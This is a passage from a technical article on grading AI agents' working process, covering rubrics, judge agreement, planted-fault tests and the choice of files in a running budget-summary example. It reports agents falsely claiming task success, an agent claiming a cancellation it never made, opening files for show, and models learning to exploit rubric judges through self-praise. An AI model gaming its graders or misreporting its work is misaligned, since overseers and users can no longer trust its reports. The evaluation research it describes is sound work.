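Gupta and Chandwani credit the expert authors and the observable boundaries. They may be right, but the author, the number of criteria and the wording all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Agreement on the second rubric hints that observable boundaries help, though there are only four criteria to compare. Agreement was highest, at 0.67, on testing the build, where a score of 4 requires the agent to have opened a preview and fixed something it saw there. It was lowest, at 0.34, on building the components,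 where a 4 requires things like "full variant coverage".

Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. A human expert's ratings of individual runs had almost no agreement with the judges' process scores (a kappa of 0.06). The expert rated the finished pages, while the judges scored the work behind them, so the low agreement is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. But it also means that no human directly checked the process scores.

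An observable criterion can also be trivial. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full rubric for a task that involves reconciling three files of sales records. An agent that reads all three files in one call can score 0.8 or more for efficiency, while one that reads them one at a time over three turns scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Few finance teams would care about this difference, though graders should easily agree on it.

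### Tying each criterion to the task

A criterion may also demand something the task doesn't require. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) guards against this by requiring every checklist item to quote the task's instruction word for word. People write the general rules once, and a language model applies them to each task's instruction and official test program without seeing any run, result or reference solution. A program then checks that each item's quotation appears in the instruction, that any test the item cites exists, and that the item isn't just a copy of test code.

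Under this rule, the phrase "approved travel budget" in the instruction would support a criterion about using the approved version, but nothing in the instruction would support one about contractor travel, because the user never mentioned the policy. A rule that allowed quotations only from the instruction would therefore exclude criteria about supporting documents that agents tend to skip. Evaluators who score file use should also accept quotations from documents in force in the workspace, such as the sentence in travel_policy.docx.

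Qin and colleagues produced 713 items for the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, which compares agents with and without written guidance called "skills". Existing tests covered 82% of the items, so most items concern what the agent produced, and the score is closer to partial credit than to a process score. The way the method handles evidence is still useful for scoring process.

A judge model reads the log and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may rely on tool outputs and file contents that appear in the log, but not on the agent's own claims. It abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence, and the score leaves those items out:

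score = yes ÷ (yes + no)

Suppose a travel run gets three yeses, one no and one abstention on the five criteria. Its score is 3/4, or 75%. If the missing evidence turned up, the score would become 60% or 80%, so the undecided criterion would determine whether the run reached a pass mark of 80%. A run with one yes and four abstentions would score 100%. Qin and colleagues therefore also report evidence coverage, the share of items that the judge could decide, which is 80% for the first run and 20% for the second.

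Niu and colleagues do the opposite and give zero for any criterion that the judge can't assess. This rule suits the files an agent delivers, because the agent is responsible for them and a lack of sources for a reader to check is a flaw in the report. The other rule suits logs, which are the evaluator's responsibility, because an agent shouldn't lose marks when the harness fails to save a tool result.

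Treating every abstention as a "no" would have made the checklist look better by widening the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs, from 0.338 to 0.445 with the official result included in the score. Qin and colleagues rejected this because it treats missing evidence as evidence of failure. Part of the increase would also have been automatic. When a run passes the official tests, their script changes every item covered by a test to "yes", even if the judge had abstained on it, so the remaining abstentions must fall disproportionately on failing runs.

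### What the checklist tests found

When the judge used a checklist to score runs from the log alone, a randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failing one about 69% of the time, compared with 62% when the same judge gave each run a single overall score. On runs that both methods had scored, the checklist's advantage was 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so there may be no real difference.

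The comparison with human preferences is more encouraging, although it covers only 96 runs of 12 tasks. When annotators compared two runs of the same task, the checklist matched their preference 73% of the time and the single overall score matched it 61% of the time. TICK, an earlier method that generates yes-or-no questions for each instruction but doesn't quote it, matched 69% of the time, and using the same five questions for every task matched 57%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from task-specific questions. The quotations are still useful because they let anyone check where a criterion came from.

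In another test, Qin and colleagues took items the judge had marked "yes" and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value. The judge's verdict changed to "no" or "abstain" in 78% of cases and stayed "yes" in the other 22%. That is a high error rate for a criterion such as "Research is 200,000", because a program would have caught the wrong value every time.

The method's usefulness depends heavily on the log. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items, and 58 of 74 pairs of successful and unsuccessful runs got identical scores. In one pair, both agents met all three requirements in the bug report, and only the official tests revealed that one fix was wrong. Better logs might reduce the abstentions, but they would not correct a checklist that omits a necessary requirement.

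Qin and colleagues also looked at 879 pairs of runs, one with a skill and one without, in which both runs failed. With the skill, the score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of the pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. They present these as effects that pass rates hide. Some probably are, but random variation between runs could also produce similar shares of rises and falls. Repeating each run would help separate the skill's effects from this variation.

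### When an early mistake carries into later work

So far each criterion has stood alone, but in a longer job, an agent's early choices affect everything that follows. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 11 professional projects, with 150 subtasks in total, from real materials. The projects include a refinancing, an audit and the design of a home. New documents and client feedback arrive along the way. Later subtasks use the agent's own earlier files, and the evaluators never replace these with correct ones, even if they contain mistakes.

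The evaluation keeps a copy of every submission and grades it against what the agent could have known at the time. The average of these grades is the process score. The final package gets a separate score for the quality of its files, their consistency with each other and whether the client could accept the whole. Claude Opus 5 had the best final score, 65.0 out of 100, and averaged 79.8 on its subtasks. All seven systems scored lower on the final package than on their subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. The final package also has to meet requirements that no single subtask had, so the gap doesn't measure how much the work deteriorated. The process score is based on intermediate files, so it doesn't directly show which sources an agent read.

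Keeping subtask scores separate from the final score can show both a missed handoff and its later repair, which neither score would show alone. In a forensic investigation, Claude scored zero on the second subtask because it never submitted a required workbook. During the third subtask, it found that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows of transactions. Its final score of 84.1 was the highest on that project.

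When later work builds on earlier work, one mistake can make an agent fail several criteria. Suppose the travel task has four stages: copy the department figures into a table, calculate each department's share of the total, write the summary, and draft a note to the finance director. Agent A copies the figures from budget_v2.xlsx and does everything else correctly. Its table lists 180,000 for Research out of a total of 480,000, so it reports a share of 37.5%. The approved figures would give 41.7%. If every stage is checked against the approved budget, all four are wrong and the agent scores 0 out of 4.

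Agent B copies the right figures, then makes three unrelated mistakes, one in each of the other stages. It scores 1 out of 4, which is higher than the score of the agent that made only one mistake.

A fairer method would penalize Agent A for the wrong version only once, when it chose the file, and grade each later step against the data it was working from. The grader would calculate the expected share from the agent's own table and accept 37.5%. Agent A would then score 3 out of 4, and Agent B would still score 1. *WebArena-Pro* instead fails every criterion whose prerequisite failed. That suits a measure of how much of a job got done, but it makes the source of the failure harder to find.

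However, an agent shouldn't be excused for repeating an earlier mistake once it has a new reason to check it. If an email at the third stage repeats that v3 is the approved budget, and Agent A leaves 180,000 in the summary, it has made a second mistake. Similarly, in one DeliverBench project, client feedback corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a change note but left the old amount in the schedule that fed the calculations. Failing to apply the correction was a new error, wherever the first figure came from.

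Liu and colleagues don't give a rule for discounting inherited errors in the stage scores. The final score counts each criterion once, even if it covers several files, which prevents some of the repeated counting. Evaluators should still grade the final package against the approved budget, because an error in the agent's own table gives the finance director a wrong summary even if the agent worked sensibly from that table.

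Another approach is to give the agent a correct file before each stage. This isolates its skill at the later steps and makes agents easier to compare. However, evaluators can no longer see whether an agent notices and repairs its own earlier mistakes, as Claude did with the missing workbook.

The rubric itself can also cause double counting, for example if it awards points for "The figures come from v3" and deducts points for "The figures come from a draft".

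### Averages, weights, thresholds and disqualifying criteria

Most rubrics average their criteria, which makes a failure on any one of them equally easy to offset. Suppose the travel rubric has 19 equally weighted criteria, about the average number for a task in Workspace-Bench, and one of them requires the figures to come from the approved version. With a pass threshold of 80%, a run that fails only that criterion passes with 18/19, or 94.7%, and a run that fails any three criteria still passes.

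Giving the version criterion more weight helps, but the weight has to be large. With a weight of 5 and all the others at 1, a run that fails only on the version scores 18/23, or 78.3%, just below the threshold. But the extra weight also lets a run that uses the right version fail more of the other criteria and still pass.

| Rule, with a threshold of 80% | Run that fails only the version criterion | Run that fails four other criteria |
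|---|---|---|
| 19 equal criteria | 94.7%, passes | 78.9%, fails |
| Version criterion has a weight of 5 | 78.3%, fails | 82.6%, passes |
| Equal criteria, but the wrong version disqualifies the run | Fails | 78.9%, fails |

A disqualifying criterion fails the run regardless of its other scores. That is usually right for a summary built on the wrong budget, since good formatting doesn't make up for it. But it also means a single grading error can fail a run. Suppose a grader wrongly marks a satisfied criterion as failed 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. On 19 equal criteria, a flawless run has about a 1% chance of scoring below 80%, because that takes at least four errors. Its chance of failing rises to at least 5% with one disqualifying criterion and at least 23% with five. Cao and colleagues' gate, which multiplies six checks together, has the same weakness.

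DeliverBench shows how a disqualification on one project can change a system's overall rank. Its criteria carry positive or negative weights of up to 10, and a few "fatal" conditions reduce a project's final score to zero. Kimi K3 scored zero on the refinancing project, presumably because of such a condition, and came fourth overall with an average of 59.4. If it had scored 28.4 there, the lowest score any other system got on that project, its average would have been 62.0 and it would have come third. In a separate check, an expert and the judge agreed on 93.3% of 478 decisions, but it covered another system's work on three other projects, so it can't confirm that Kimi K3's zero was correct.

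Disqualifying criteria should be few and require positive evidence of a fault, and code should check them wherever possible. An evaluator can safely fail a run because the summary gives 180,000 as the current Research figure, but not because the log doesn't show the agent reading v3, since the agent may have read a PDF copy. If the verdict on a disqualifying criterion is "cannot tell", a person should look at the run before scoring it as a pass or a failure.

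Averaging over the steps of a run causes a further problem, because a single bad decision counts for less the longer the run is. Wu and colleagues score every turn in ClawTrack with the formula

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

and then take the mean over all turns. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. An agent pursuing the wrong goal gets nothing for that turn, however efficiently it works. Now suppose a travel agent takes ten turns and scores 0.8 on nine of them, but gets 0 on the turn where it copies the figures from v2. Its process score is 0.72, comfortably above ClawTrack's threshold of 0.60. If it had taken 20 turns, the score would have been 0.76. An average like this may describe an agent's general working habits fairly well, but it can't replace a separate criterion for the version.

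### One combined score or two

Merging an outcome score and a process score into a single number makes a leaderboard simpler, but when the two scores disagree, the ranking depends on their weights. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models on 48 tasks for both their results and the quality of their steps. The two scores put most of the models in the same order but reversed two neighbouring pairs.

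| Model | Outcome (out of 10) | Steps (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 6.36 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 6.10 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 5.28 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 4.97 | 65.0 |

When both scores are put on the same scale and combined, the ranking depends on how much weight the outcome gets. GPT-5.6-Luna ranks ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash if the outcome counts for 50%, but behind it if the outcome counts for 70%. The order changes at about 58%, and the data don't show whether the correct weight is above or below that. For the other pair, the order changes at about 52%.

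The evidence for the reversals is not very strong. The outcome score is an average over three runs, while the step score comes from one selected run, a successful one if there was any. Selecting runs this way doesn't obviously explain the reversals, because in both pairs the model that succeeded at least once on more tasks got the lower step score. But the score differences are small, and the same eight models served as the judges, so the judging could have favoured some models.

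ClawTrack scores task and process separately and sets a threshold for each. A run passes only if it scores at least 0.75 on the task and at least 0.60 on process, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. In one run, the agent got a perfect task score but made irrelevant searches from the fifth turn to the twelfth. Its process score was 0.38, so the run failed. An equally weighted average of the two scores would have been 0.69, which might well have passed.

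Wu and colleagues tested 21 models on 320 tasks in simulated workplaces and report that the double threshold filters out 21.2% of "lucky passes", though it isn't clear what that is a percentage of. The correlation between the two scores was 0.47, so they are related but far from interchangeable. It is also unclear whether the filtered runs were lucky, since runs also lose marks under the rubric for harmless habits such as opening files one at a time.

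They also ran an experiment that *AgentLens* left for future work. They trained three small models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. The models trained on high-scoring runs did better even on the task score, which ignores process. The smallest model scored 0.41 compared with 0.33, and the largest 0.64 compared with 0.55. This is some of the better evidence that a process score contains information that the outcome doesn't. However, the runs came from several models and three benchmarks, so choosing the highest scores may have favoured runs from stronger models or particular kinds of task.

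For file use, the most informative report is probably a count of the runs that passed on both outcome and process, on outcome only, on process only, and on neither. A pass on process only suggests that the agent found the right files but then mishandled them. A person should first read the runs that passed on outcome only, to tell lucky guesses from sound work.

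## Testing whether the grader is right

When a run gets the right result but a bad process score, the agent may have been careless or the grader may have made a mistake. An evaluator can test the grader by checking whether different graders agree about the same runs, whether the grader detects real failures, and whether its score predicts anything that matters, such as whether the agent will still succeed after somebody changes the files. Agreement is the easiest to measure, but a grader can agree with others and still miss most failures.

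### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a judge model and a human expert each decide whether 100 travel runs used the approved budget properly.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs. But most of the runs are fine, so two graders who passed nearly everything would agree often even if neither looked at the logs. A judge that passed all 100 runs would match the expert on 87. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

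κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would pass a run with probability 0.93 × 0.87, or 0.809, and both would fail it with probability 0.07 × 0.13, or 0.009. Chance agreement is therefore 0.818, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.818) ÷ (1 − 0.818), or about 0.45.

The expert failed 13 runs, and the judge caught only 5 of them. Kappa doesn't measure this because it stays the same when the two graders swap verdicts. After a swap it would still be 0.45, but the judge would catch 5 of 7 failures and raise eight false alarms instead of two. An evaluator should report separately the share of real failures the judge caught (here 38%) and the share of sound runs it wrongly failed (2%). The expert can also be wrong or be grading something different, as in LH-Bench, where judges agreed fairly well with each other but hardly at all with the expert.

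Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), a human author and a Claude model reviewed 251 candidate test questions. One rejected two questions and the other rejected only one of those two, so they agreed on 250 (99.6%). Kappa was only 0.665, but it would have been 1 if they had agreed on the remaining question.

Machine labels are also hard to check when faults are rare. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 runs of a tool-using agent built on six different models. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled faults in the process, such as ignoring an error or writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity. By these labels, 9.3% of the runs that passed the task's own test contained a fault.

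Two people independently labelled 300 of the runs. They agreed on 92.7%, with a kappa of 0.62, and the machine labels matched the final human labels on 280, or 93.3%. But the people found only 25 faulty runs, so labelling every run normal would have matched on 275. The machine could have caught anywhere from 5 to all 25 of the faulty runs and still matched on 280.

In the paper, the machine flagged 14.8% of the runs in the test set, while people flagged 8.3% of the 300 they checked from that set. If those 300 were typical, nearly all of the 20 disagreements were false alarms, and people recognised a fault in only a little over half of the runs the machine flagged. In a second check, on 140 runs chosen to include more faults of each type, the machine and the people both found a fault in 103 runs and disagreed about 12. The machine therefore caught at least 103 of 115 faulty runs, or 90%. It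 also placed the start of the fault within one step of the human answer in 97 of the 103.

The machine labels probably catch most faults but flag too many runs. The second check is weaker evidence than it looks if Liu and colleagues chose the runs by their machine labels, because runs with missed faults would then have been unlikely to be selected. The 9.3% figure also comes from an earlier round of labelling than the one people checked, so it is a rough estimate.

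### Planted faults and their clean originals

An evaluator can test whether a grader notices failures by deliberately introducing some. Mohammadi does this in *trajectory-judge*, the simulated refund desk with the mandatory eligibility check. A script handles each request correctly. Another program changes one step of the script and runs the edited version, so the tool results in the faulty run are genuine. The test set contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

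One judge, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with each of those four faults, but it can't have detected the faults, because it received the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one. It tended to flag certain kinds of reply. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, and none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent referred an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order to a colleague. Faults that occurred only in refund runs therefore got high recall (the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged).

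Paired discrimination removes this illusion by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The score is +1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no clean original, and 0 for a judge that can't tell the two apart, however many faulty runs it flags. The table also includes a step judge, which was the same model shown every step and told to check each one.

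| Planted fault | Reply judge: recall | Reply judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looked up an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
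| Stopped before finishing | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The step judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's real runs were faulty, nearly half of the runs the judge flagged would be sound.

The judge's results depended on its instruction as well as on what it could see. When it saw every step but had to decide only whether the reply gave cause for concern, its paired discrimination on the first four faults fell to +0.69. It still caught every refund made without the check or for the wrong amount, but it missed 44 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

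Seeing the steps did little to help the judge check the reply. It always flagged an invented voucher, but it caught only one of 42 runs with the other three invented promises. In one of the runs it missed, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In the travel case, it would be sensible to use separate judge calls to check the steps and to check the closing message for false claims.

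A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero. A majority vote over three verdicts from the larger judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the three verdicts mostly missed the same faults.

Both models are small and old, and the results come from a single scripted desk. Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 itself handled 60 requests, programmed checks found faults in 13 runs, all cases of stopping too early. The step judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session.

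### Planting a stale version and an ignored document

The same method works for file use. Take a clean travel run that reads the approval, budget_v3.xlsx and the policy, then writes the summary. An evaluator can plant a stale-version fault in three steps:

1. Replace the call that opens budget_v3.xlsx with one that opens budget_v2.xlsx.
2. Change the call that writes summary.docx so that it gives Sales 300,000 and Research 180,000.
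3. Run the edited calls in a fresh copy of the folder, so that the log contains what the tools really returned.

The closing message still gives a total of 480,000, so a judge given only this message should have a paired discrimination of about zero. A clearly higher figure would mean the test contains an unintended clue. A judge that is also given the summary has different figures for the two runs, but it can't determine which are right without the approved budget.

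To plant an ignored-document fault, the evaluator deletes the call that opens travel_policy.docx and runs the rest. The summary stays the same because there is no contractor travel this year. The evaluator also has to delete any remark such as "I have checked the policy", or the judge may catch the false claim and get credit for noticing the missing read. A second version of the folder could contain contractor travel, which the clean run correctly leaves out. Without the policy, the faulty run would count it and report a wrong total.

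The test also needs harmless edits. For example, the agent might open v2 to compare it with v3 but take its figures from v3. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 50 stale-version runs and 15 of their 50 clean originals, a paired discrimination of +0.50. If it also flags 35 of 50 runs with this harmless edit, it is mostly reacting to "budget_v2" appearing in the log.

### False claims of completion

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies runs in which the agent claims success but the system's record shows that it failed. These false claims of completion aren't directly connected to file choice, since an agent can copy from v2 and truthfully report that it has written a summary. The results still matter here because they show what can mislead a judge.

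The main data are 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated personal apps and record whether they succeeded. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs by two kinds of agent that sometimes admitted failure. The agents recorded success in 76% of these runs.

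Five judge models read a sample of the τ²-bench runs under five different prompts. One measure of their accuracy is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, which is 0.50 for guessing. The best score was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve it. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training and ran thousands of times faster.

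Confident endings seem to have raised the judges' scores. Three of the judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the runs ended in phrases like "successfully updated" than when the agent reported a problem. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agent's calls, Advani reports that they treated longer sequences of calls as a sign of completion.

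Two of the paper's other comparisons make the judges look worse than they were. On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. That test contained only failed runs. The agent had falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the rest. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, while the classifier had to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The right answer for the judges was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.50.

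The paper also reports that when each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The same table shows that 50% of the classifier's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct. These numbers imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of the runs in the judge's test would catch only about 22% of the false successes there.

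The result of 0.83 against 0.64 doesn't have this problem and is better evidence. Still, the judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifier's score fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. The classifier is mainly useful for choosing which runs a person should read.

### Judging single steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. The 200 tasks range from research questions to customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.77.

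The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have made their answers more alike. To check, Fan and colleagues had other people label 100 of the runs without the suggestions, and these labels matched the originals on 84.1% of the steps. They conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. But a modest bias would produce the same drop in agreement, so 84% is the safer estimate of how often people agree on such labels.

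The best of 20 judge models, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, matched the human labels on 81.6% of the steps, which is close to that. Marking every step as correct would have matched roughly 60%. The model's accuracy fell to 65.8% when it had to find the first wrong step in a run or recognise that there was none. The judges tended to mark too many steps as correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps. This matters for file use because a judge has to distinguish opening an old draft, which is neutral, from relying on it, which is wrong.

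The results depend on what counts as a wrong step. In *AgentProcessBench*, a wrong step gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask. A single early error can therefore determine many later labels, as in the four-stage travel task.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of this rule by having judges pick the best of eight attempts at research questions from GAIA. The judge first kept the attempts it rated as successful, then chose among them by the quality of their steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose correctly 64.2% of the time with spreading errors, but only 50.9% when it judged each step separately. Judging steps separately also lowered Gemini's accuracy from 58.5% to 52.8%, but raised DeepSeek's without thinking from 49.1% to 52.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so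 the largest change would be seven questions. A team that compares judges should at least use the same rule for all of them.

Clear definitions help judges agree with human labels. In *OpenClawBench*, adding a written guide to the fault types raised F1 against the human labels from 0.29 to 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.30 to 0.70 for MiniMax-M3. In a separate test against the machine labels, GPT-5.4, which had not been trained on the labelled runs, flagged 42% of the runs, although only 15% had a fault label. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained on such labels caught the same share of faults, 81%, while flagging 18% of the runs. Part of its advantage may be that it had learned how this labeller assigns fault labels.

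### Does the score predict anything?

The experiment with eight attempts also gives some evidence that step scores are useful. All five judges chose better when they considered both the steps and the likely outcome than when they considered the likely outcome alone, with gains of one to eight questions. For the three strongest judges, choosing by the share of good steps alone did worse than choosing by the likely outcome, so the step scores worked best as a supplement.

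A harder test is whether the process score predicts success after the files change. An evaluator would first score the runs in the original folder and keep only those with a correct summary, to see whether the process score adds information beyond the outcome. The evaluator would then edit approval.eml to name v2 and have the same agents repeat the task. Suppose 60 of the original runs were correct, 40 with a good process score and 20 with a poor one. If 34 of the 40 succeed after the change (85%) but only 8 of the 20 do (40%), the process score has predicted a difference that the original outcome could not.

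The difference should also appear among runs by the same agent on different tasks. Otherwise it may only show that stronger models tend to get better process scores and cope better with changes. If the two groups succeed equally often after the change, the process score may still be useful for audits, but it doesn't measure how well the agent will handle the next folder.

### When agents learn the score

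A process score becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to select or train agents. An agent can pass the check "The sentence in approval.eml reached the model" by opening the email and ignoring it, and it can get perfect recall by opening every file. If a judge relies on the agent's own account, the agent can write "I checked the policy" without opening it.

Simple rewards can make a model use tools too much or too little. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for any tool call made a great many calls, often redundant ones. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains judges that can search for evidence, rewards tool use only when the final verdict is correct. The judges searched too much without this condition and too little when only the verdict was rewarded.

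Agents can game judged criteria in subtler ways. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent that needs to show repeated attempts at a fix can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The paper counters this with programmed checks that deduct points for such repetition and never add any, so an agent can't raise its score by gaming them.

The closest study to the problem of agents opening files for show is about search. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which an agent makes the expected calls but its reasoning doesn't depend on what they return. The paper attributes this to training that rewards only the right format and a correct answer. As evidence, it shows that an agent trained this way used fewer and fewer of its tools, which is worrying but doesn't prove that the agent ignored what the tools returned.

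Their own agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it relies on. During training, a program sometimes replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text, and the agent earns a reward if it becomes less confident that they were helpful. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several sources, the agent scored 67.2, against 61.7 for the rival method with access to the same kinds of source. However, the replacement tests only the agent's opinion of the passage. An agent could assess every passage honestly and still answer from memory, so changing a file and checking the final result is a stricter test.

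*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a rubric score can drift from quality. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that marked each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger judges.

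| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Many of the wrong credits went to answers that satisfied only some parts of a multi-part criterion. This is another reason to split "The agent read the approval and the policy" into two criteria.

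A stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, and the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a likely cause but haven't proved it. A file-use rubric made up entirely of "The agent opened…" criteria would have the same bias, so a rubric should also include criteria that an agent can fail by doing too much, such as opening the salary file.

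In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a training run with both the judge used for training and a stronger one. On difficult medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% about 240 steps into training and then fell. To counter this, they leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any particular one. On science questions, leaving out half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. This slowed the decline, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

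Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the judge, much as Mohammadi plants faults in runs. In one version, the judge gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Self-praise is similar to claiming checks that never happened, and a judge that gives credit for "I verified this against the approved budget" would probably encourage such claims.

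All three rubric studies trained models to write answers, so none of them shows how often an office agent would open files for show.

### A validation procedure

An evaluator can combine these tests into a procedure, starting with the labels that the later steps depend on.

1. Have two people grade the same runs independently, before they see the judge's verdicts. Report their agreement and kappa, then let them settle their differences and compare the judge with the result. The sample should include plenty of runs that are likely to have failed, because 300 random runs may contain only 25 failures. Workspace-Bench, for one, still lacks an agreement figure of this kind.

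2. Plant stale-version and ignored-document faults in clean runs. Report recall and paired discrimination for each fault separately, and note whether the fault changes anything that the judge can see. A single average would hide a weakness like the step judge's failure to notice invented promises.

3. Give the judge sound runs that took unusual routes. In the travel case, one might read v3 before the approval, another might use the PDF copy and the minutes, and a third might compare all the drafts. The judge should pass them all. Clean originals can't test this, because they all follow the standard route.

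4. Grade the same logs several times, and again after any change to the judge or the software that runs it. When Mohammadi ran the same prompts on a newer version of the software, the reply judge repeated only 289 of its 400 verdicts. The step judge repeated 392.

5. Keep some tasks aside until the criteria, thresholds and judge instructions are final, then measure everything once on those tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set also guided the choice of the final version of their trained model, so its headline score may be too high. AgentLens avoided this particular problem by using a pilot set. The reserved tasks are also the right place to change the files and see whether the process score predicts success. If developers later train agents on the score, the evaluator should repeat this step with new tasks, and have people or a stronger judge regrade a sample.
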